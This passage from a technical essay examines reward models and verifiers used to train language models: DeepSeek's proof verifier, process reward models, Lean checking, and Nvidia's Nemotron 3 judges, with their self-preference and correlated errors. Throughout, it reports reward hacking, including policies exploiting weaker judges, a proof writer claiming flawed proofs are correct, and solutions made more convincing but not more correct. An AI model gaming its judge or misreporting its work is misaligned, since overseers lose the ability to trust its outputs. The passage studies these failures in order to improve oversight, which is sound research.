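A reward for the verdict alone can also destabilise training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProofVerifier* that random guessing earns this reward about half the time, so garbled or repetitive reasoning that happens to end in the right verdict is rewarded and becomes more common. In the failed runs they inspected, severe decline often followed within 5 to 10 training steps. They had a language model look for such text and withheld the reward when it found any. This is simpler than DeepSeek's second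 check, but it does not test whether a criticism is true.

### Rewarding the proof writer

At first, the proof writer's reward was simply the verifier's grade. But when Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore rewarded both parts:

reward = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z), where R_Z = R_score × R_meta

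R_Y is the verifier's grade for the proof. R_score now compares the writer's own grade with the verifier's, and R_meta is the second check on the writer's self-assessment.

A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1. A proof graded 0 receives 0.24 if the writer identifies the real fault and nothing if it claims success. A proof graded 0.5 receives 0.62 with an accurate assessment and 0.50 with a claim of perfection. The writer therefore receives a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and the highest reward for fixing it first.

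On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese national school contest, the trained model outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects. DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, which could favour a model trained to score well with it. Letting the model revise its proofs over up to eight attempts raised its scores on 31 harder olympiad problems, also graded by that verifier.

The contest results are stronger evidence because mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. These results required a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and then went through up to 16 rounds of revision.

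The contest scores show that the whole system works, but not how much the verifier's size contributed. Shao and colleagues did not train a proof writer against a smaller verifier for comparison.

### Why the verifier has to keep improving

The errors the verifier misses matter more as the proof writer improves, as they do with human judges. Suppose the writer produces eight proofs of one theorem, four sound and four flawed. If the verifier rejects all four flawed proofs, they get a 0 and the sound ones get a 1, so training favours the sound ones. If it rejects only two, the other two also get a 1, and training makes their errors more likely. If it rejects none, all eight get the same score, and GRPO, the algorithm Shao and colleagues used, gets no training signal from them.

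Strong general models can have this problem too. On AdvancedMathBench, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but also 62.1% of invalid ones. If half of a writer's proofs were sound, about 39% of those it accepted would be flawed. The figure would be about 25% with GPT-5.5's error rates, but GPT-5.5 rejected 21% of valid proofs. Kong and colleagues selected proofs that were hard to judge, so error rates on ordinary proofs may well be lower.

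A better verifier needs grades for the new, harder proofs, and experts take longer to find subtle faults. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the grading:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier examines every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade are valid, the proof receives that grade. If no reported fault holds up, it receives 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

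Running the verifier repeatedly helps because it may occasionally find a fault that it usually misses. If it detects a fault in 10% of independent attempts, the chance of missing it in all 64 attempts is about 0.1%. At a 1% detection rate, that chance is 53%. Training the verifier on the resulting grades can enable it to find faults in one attempt that previously took many.

This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that its grades agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure. It also shares the main weakness of labels from weaker judges. If the verifier never notices a certain kind of fault, proofs containing it enter the training data labelled correct, and repetition does not help.

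### Models that score each step

DeepSeek's verifier gives a whole proof one grade, whereas a process reward model scores each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained process reward models with 7B and 72B parameters and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. On the hardest problems, one 7B model recognised 95.0% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones, which gives an F1 of 7.7.

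Labels for individual steps are expensive, so developers often estimate them. Another model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any completion reaches the right final answer. A wrong step can pass this test if a later step happens to make up for it. The method also requires a known final answer, so it cannot label the steps of most proofs.

| Reward model | Source of the step labels | ProcessBench F1 |
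|---|---|---|
| 7B | Completions, public data | 28.9 |
| 7B | Completions, Qwen's data | 40.1 |
| 7B | Verdicts of a 72B language model, Qwen's data | 46.5 |
| 7B | People | 56.5 |
| 7B | Cases where completions and the language model agree | 73.5 |
| 72B | Cases where completions and the language model agree | 78.3 |

Qwen's two sets of labels cover the same 860,000 solutions, so the 6.4-point gain from using a language model's verdicts comes from the labels alone. Of the first four collections in the results, the human-labelled one was the smallest but produced the best model. Increasing the model size from 7B to 72B parameters added only 4.8 points.

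The jump to 73.5 probably reflects more than cleaner labels. When Zhang and colleagues first filtered the 860,000 solutions, keeping only those on which the labels agreed, the model did about as well as when it was trained on the language model's verdicts, with 40% of the data. They later filtered a larger pool of 3 million. *Dyve* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from filtering, which raised an 8B model's score on one part of ProcessBench from 28.3 to 40.2.

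The ranking was different when the models chose the best of eight solutions. The 7B model trained on Qwen's completion labels reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. This test scores only final answers, so a model is not penalised for missing bad reasoning in a solution with the right answer.

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven model sizes from 0.5B to 72B. Accuracy rose quickly with size among the smaller models and more slowly among the larger ones. The choice of training data also made a large difference when each dataset had the same number of examples.

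Letting the reward model reason in writing can help more than adding parameters. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model that writes out its analysis and runs code to check calculations. It scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 60.0 for a version that gave only verdicts. Averaging eight judgements raised the score to 80.5, above the Qwen team's 72B model, and GenPRM's 32B version reached 82.6 the same way.

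Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a 14B model on 1,000 written analyses that matched human labels for about 8,000 steps. The model beat one with the same starting point that had learned from 712,000 labels without writing out its reasoning. It also beat their 32B version.

For these step-by-step models, label quality and written reasoning mattered more than size once a model had about 7B parameters. Size seems to matter more for judging whole proofs. Yang and colleagues trained three verifiers on the same 20,000 examples. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.8% at 8B, from 71.9% to 79.0% at 14B and from 72.5% to 82.4% at 32B. The three models were almost equally accurate before training, but the larger ones gained more from it. The test had only 238 proofs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

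Good labels can still make up for a large gap in general ability. Kong and colleagues' final 35B verifier scored 82.1 on their 94 test proofs, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. The largest single gain, from 66.4 to 79.1, came from adding correct proofs to training data that had contained too many flawed ones. The last 3 points came from accepting a proof only if it passed all eight separate checks. The training data included other proofs of problems from the same benchmark, which probably helped the verifier's score.

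These comparisons measure how well models check or select solutions. None of them compares proof writers trained against small and large verifiers, so it remains unknown whether DeepSeek needed a verifier with 685B parameters.

### What Lean can and cannot check

A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs written in a formal language, in which every step must follow from exact rules. If the policy writes formal proofs of given statements, Lean can supply the reward without a learned judge. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cite examples from 2026, including LeanTutor, which checks students' proofs step by step, and a method that trains formal provers on Lean's verdicts.

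Lean can check a proof written in ordinary language only after it has been translated into formal language, which is difficult. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to label training data for a learned verifier, so that proofs need no translation when the verifier is used. Claude models wrote proofs with a formal version of each sentence, without seeing Lean's response. The team labelled the steps before the first failure as correct, and the failed step and all later ones as incorrect. Another model call tried to remove failures that came only from the formal language. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,000 labelled steps, without human annotators.

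With these labels, a 4B verifier labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, compared with 60.3% for one trained on human labels for shorter solutions. Doubling the verifier's size to 8B raised this only to 75.0%. On human-graded olympiad proofs, however, the 4B verifier's balanced accuracy was only 66.4%, while the much more capable Claude Fable 5.1 reached 85.4% without special training. The team did not use its verifiers to train a proof writer.

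A pass from Lean is much more informative than a failure. Before the final filtering, the team had Claude Opus 5 review a sample of proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 that the procedure had labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. In many of these 20 cases, the proof was probably sound and the error was in the Lean translation. A policy rewarded directly on such translations would be penalised for good proofs.

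Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. The correct formal statement is that for every number n there is such a p larger than n. If the author forgets the words "larger than n", the prime 3 satisfies the statement for every n, because 5 is also prime. Lean would accept this one-line proof, although it does not show that there are infinitely many such primes.

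People who write the formal statements in advance can check each one once, and the policy cannot change it, but when a model translates as it goes, every translation needs checking. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave this task to a language model, which discarded badly posed statements and proofs whose wording did not match their formal version. Their procedure therefore still relies on a learned judge to compare two versions of an argument, but not to decide whether the formal proof is valid.

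## Reward models as large as the policy in Nemotron 3

DeepSeek trained its proof writer against a verifier of the same size. In June 2026, Nvidia did the same for open-ended chat, training its 550B model Nemotron 3 Ultra with a generative reward model built on Ultra itself. Nvidia had trained the smaller models in the family, Nano and Super, with reward models built on Alibaba's 235B Qwen3.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describe Nvidia's original Nemotron 3 family. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an October update in which a new version of Super learned from the Ultra reward model. The table gives total and active parameters. The ratio is the reward model's size divided by the policy's.

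| Policy | Policy size (total / active) | Reward model size (total / active) | Ratio (total / active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 30B / 3B | 235B / 22B (Qwen3) | 7.8 / 7.3 |
| Super | 120B / 12B | 235B / 22B (Qwen3) | 2.0 / 1.8 |
| Ultra | 550B / 55B | 550B / 55B (Ultra) | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| 3.5 Super | 120B / 12B | 550B / 55B (Ultra) | 4.6 / 4.6 |

Ultra's reward model is the largest in absolute terms but the smallest relative to its policy. If Nvidia had kept the Qwen3 reward model for Ultra, that reward model would have been less than half the size of the policy.

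### Why Nvidia built a larger judge

Nvidia reports that its policies exploited weaknesses in the reward model more often as they became larger and more capable, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Judges that reason before scoring reduced the problem, but "substantial failure cases still remain". The company therefore increased the size of the reward model and the amount of training data. It gives no examples or failure rates to support this explanation.

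Earlier experiments do not clearly support the part about policies. Gao and colleagues found that a 6B policy exploited a reward model no more than a 1.2B policy did, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw similar exploitation rates in policies from 7B to 32B. All these policies were far smaller than Ultra, so a difference could still appear at larger sizes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues' result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI.

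The part about judges has more support. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found that, within one model family, policies exploited weaker judges faster. But the study included only one judge smaller than its policy, and that judge came from another family and was about as good at the task. It therefore provides little evidence about the situation Nvidia describes, in which the policy is stronger than its judge.

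The three Nemotron 3 reports do not compare their reward models with smaller ones in the sections on human-feedback training. Comparing Ultra's reward model with Super's would not isolate the effect of size, because the two also differ in starting model and training data and were used to train different policies. Nemotron 3 therefore shows that Nvidia judged a reward model as large as the policy to be worth using, but not what effect the size had. Nvidia's controlled comparison for Nemotron-Cascade included no reward model larger than 72B.

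Outside researchers could run the missing test because Nvidia has published the Ultra reward model's weights, but it would be expensive. The model card (NVIDIA, 2026) lists 16 H100 processors as the minimum for running the reward model, before any policy training.

### How the judge learns to score

The reward model takes a conversation and two possible answers as input. It generates its reasoning, then scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 to 6, where 1 means the first answer is much better and 6 means the second is much better.

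*Nemotron 3 Nano* gives the reward used to train its judge with GRPO:

reward = −10 × F − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking|

F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. The errors measure how far the judge's scores and ranking are from the labels in the preference data. Suppose the labels are scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2. A judge that gives scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 3 gets a reward of −2. A judge that reverses the preference, giving scores of 2 and 4 and a ranking of 5, gets −7. Each pair appears in the training data in both orders so that the judge does not learn to favour one position.

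This reward does not depend on the judge's reasoning. DeepSeek added a second check for its proof verifier because a similar reward let the verifier justify correct grades with invented faults. A chat judge trained this way could also give the right scores for bad reasons, and might then misjudge unfamiliar answers.

During Nano's chat training, the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compared each answer with the next and the last with the first. Each answer appeared in two comparisons, once in each position, and its reward was the average of its two scores. Averaging scores gives finer rewards than counting wins. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used the same Qwen3 model as its judge but compared every pair of answers.

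If the judge gives both answers the same score, the ranking breaks the tie. The first answer gains 3.5 minus the ranking, and the second loses the same amount. With two scores of 4 and a ranking of 2, the answers end up with 5.5 and 2.5. Oddly, these tied answers end up three points apart, while answers scored 4 and 3 with the same ranking stay one point apart.

Nano's answers also grew longer quickly during this training, although its judge was nearly eight times its size. Most of the extra text was in Nano's reasoning, which is not given to the judge, so a better judge could not have detected it. Nvidia added a length correction that gives the answer with the shortest reasoning in each group of 16 half a point more than the one with the longest. The same rule applies to the final answers. The shortest reasoning and the shortest final answer can each receive another half point if the answer's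 quality score is in the top fifth of the group. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

### Written principles

Training a judge only on general preferences does not teach it a developer's policy on a particular subject, so Nvidia trained Super's judge to follow written principles. Nvidia used these principles to guide Super's behaviour on topics such as safety and its own identity. Super learned from the judge throughout the main reinforcement learning stage and in a separate chat stage at the end.

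In an example from the NVIDIA model card for Ultra's judge, a user asks about the weather in Los Angeles. One answer says only that it has no access to current data, and the other gives the usual temperature range of 18 to 27 °C. A judge of general helpfulness might prefer the second answer, but the example's principle requires the answer to state that it has no real-time data, which favours the first.

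When there are several principles, Ultra's judge gives two scores and a ranking for each, then an overall judgement. Nvidia used only the overall scores as rewards for Ultra, but for 3.5 Super it used the average of the scores for each principle. Averaging gives every principle the same weight, whereas one strong impression can outweigh the rest in an overall judgement.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes two other changes. Nvidia trained a version of the Ultra judge that reasons more briefly, which made policy training substantially faster. It also replaced the ring with a fixed opponent, Google's Gemma 4 31B. The judge compares each of the policy's answers with one from Gemma, so all the answers to a prompt are held to the same standard instead of being compared with their neighbours in the ring. A fixed opponent could become less useful if the policy learns to beat it easily,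 since the scores may then bunch together at the top.

### From the chat specialist to the final model

Nvidia used the Ultra judge to train a specialist called the chat teacher, one of more than ten teachers for different skills. The chat teacher went through several rounds of reinforcement learning. After each round, the team tested it on internal chat benchmarks to look for weaknesses, then collected training data to address them. The team could change the principles between rounds without retraining the judge.

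Nvidia then transferred the teachers' skills to a single student model by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that subject calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.1, the signal is log 4, or about 1.4, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the signal is −1.4. The student learns from every token instead of from one score for the whole answer. The reward model is not used in this step, but it affects the student through the chat teacher and through a teacher for instruction following and factuality, whose training also included reinforcement learning from human feedback.

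Nvidia carried out the transfer twice. Before the second, it trained a new chat teacher, starting from the model the first transfer had produced. Nvidia found that the share of a teacher's advantage that reached the final model ranged from 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, to 173% on a test of terminal use, where the final model outperformed its teacher. None of the 11 benchmarks in this comparison measures how much people like open-ended answers, so the results don't show how much of the chat teacher's improvement carried over.

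### When the judge and the policy share a checkpoint

Nvidia built the judge from the version of Ultra that had finished supervised training but not reinforcement learning, so the judge and the policy share their pre-training and their early training on example answers. If this training left both with the same wrong date for a treaty, the judge will accept answers that repeat the date and may mark down answers that correct it. A larger model makes fewer such mistakes, but a judge built from the same model cannot be relied on to catch the ones that remain.

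The training shared by the new judge and the policy included some chat examples selected with an earlier Nvidia reward model. For these, Nvidia sampled several answers from GLM-5, another developer's model, and kept the one the reward model rated highest. Both the judge and the policy could have learned any systematic preference in those ratings.

The closest experiment is in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), where Gemma 3 12B was trained to solve school mathematics problems with itself as the judge. The judge did not see the correct answers. In three of five runs, the share of solutions it accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share that were correct did not change significantly. The judge accepted 54% of wrong solutions before training and 75–82% afterwards.

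The wrong solutions also fooled Qwen3 4B, a judge from another model family, which accepted 35% of them before training and 62–64% in the exploited runs that the researchers checked. The policy had apparently learned to write wrong solutions that look convincing to models in general.

Changing the judge's task worked much better. When Qwen3 4B had to solve each problem before seeing the policy's solution, it accepted only one or two of 196 wrong solutions. Using this procedure for the reward prevented the problem in all three runs that used it. But the procedure suits problems with a single right answer, and most chat prompts have many good answers. The Gemma judge was also much smaller than Ultra and had no special training as a judge, so Ultra's judge may be harder to fool.

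A different problem arises if the policy becomes more accurate than the judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones, because a judge cannot recognise a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. Ultra's second chat teacher started from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning and one round of distillation, while its judge came from an earlier stage.

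### How much judges favour their own answers

A judge may also favour answers because its own model wrote them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on criteria that a program could check. They calculated

self-preference ratio = rate of wrongly passing its own failures / rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failures

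A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. The 235B Qwen3 had a ratio of 0.83, which was not clearly different from 1. On instruction following, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these were statistically significant. Self-preference was stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked criteria one by one. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

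Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer another explanation for such results. A model that answers a question wrongly may judge answers to it poorly, whoever wrote them. They repeated earlier experiments, replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges' general uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the earlier results were no longer significant.

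Some of the remaining bias grew with the size of the judge. On a test of open-ended answers, Qwen2.5 judges with up to 3B parameters showed no excess preference for their own worse answers. The excess was 4.9 percentage points at 7B, 9.2 at 14B and 11.9 at 32B. These results cover one model family on one test, and other language models supplied the correct verdicts, but they give no reason to expect larger judges to be free of the bias. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found no clear bias when Claude and GPT models judged whether agents had cheated on machine learning tasks. The estimated effects of judging a model from the same family were −0.8 and 2.5 percentage points, and both margins of error included zero.

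Self-preference is probably a smaller problem in Nemotron's training than in a contest between models. In the ring, the policy wrote both answers, so a general preference for its writing favours neither. When the opponent is Gemma's answer, that preference raises the scores of all the policy's answers, and GRPO then subtracts the group's average. Shared factual errors do not cancel out this way, and self-preference would still matter if the judge preferred the answers most typical of its own model, because training would then reinforce the policy's existing habits.

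### A judge from another family

Taking the judge from a different model family, the usual response to these concerns, helps less than one might expect because models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

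Judges also favour similar models outside their own family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Family still mattered in some cases. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from the 7B model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the 7B model was right less often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%).

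The judge's accuracy can matter more than its model family. In the next table, 10% of the policy's claims are false. The last column shows the share of claims on which both the policy and the judge are wrong, calculated with Gorbett and colleagues' formula and the average correlations they measured within and across families.

| Judge | Judge's error rate | Correlation of errors | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
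| Same family | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Another family, equally accurate | 5% | 0.26 | 2.2% |
| Another family, less accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |

An equally accurate judge from another family is the best choice here, but a judge from the policy's own family is better than an outsider that makes twice as many errors. If the error correlation within the family is above about 0.43, the less accurate outsider becomes the better of those two. A judge built from the policy's own checkpoint could well exceed that level, since Gorbett and colleagues measured different models from the same family, not two versions of one model. Their models also judged fixed claims, and they note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges text that the other wrote.

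Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine frontier judges provided only about as much independent information as two. They also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

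The reward models for Nano and Super came from Qwen3, a different model family from Nemotron. They were not fully independent of the policies, because Qwen models also generated some of the Nemotron training data. For Super, the 235B Qwen3 itself helped produce conversations about using tools. Nvidia switched to its own model for Ultra, which gave it a larger reward model but less independence, though the loss was probably smaller than the change of family suggests.

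### What developers disclose

Several developers have given sizes for both a policy and its reward model, though for very different kinds of system.

| Developer and system | Largest policy | Reward model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 175B | 6B | 0.03 |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless assistant (2022) | 52B | 52B | 1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen2.5 (2024) | 72B | 72B | 1 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) | 685B | 685B | 1 |
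| Amazon, Rufus-Air (2026) | 106B | 8B | 0.08 |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 550B | 550B | 1 |

A reward model as large as the policy is therefore not new. Anthropic used one four years before Ultra, when its largest policy had about a tenth as many parameters as Ultra. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from 2022 research papers, so they don't establish what the companies use for their current models.

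DeepSeek's paper describes a verifier for proofs, not a judge for general chat. The published results for the company's general judges, which have 27B and 671B parameters, come only from fixed tests. The Google study of reward model ensembles used research models with up to 3B parameters, so their sizes are not evidence of how Google trains Gemini.

Parameter counts also leave out most of what a reader needs to judge these choices. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* compares its 72B reward model with two 70B models and a 340B one on fixed benchmarks, which the Qwen team considers poor predictors of training results. Nvidia discloses more than most about the Ultra judge, including its weights and training method, and plans to release an updated version of its preference data. But the team used internal benchmarks to decide what to change after each round of chat training, so outsiders cannot fully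 retrace those decisions.
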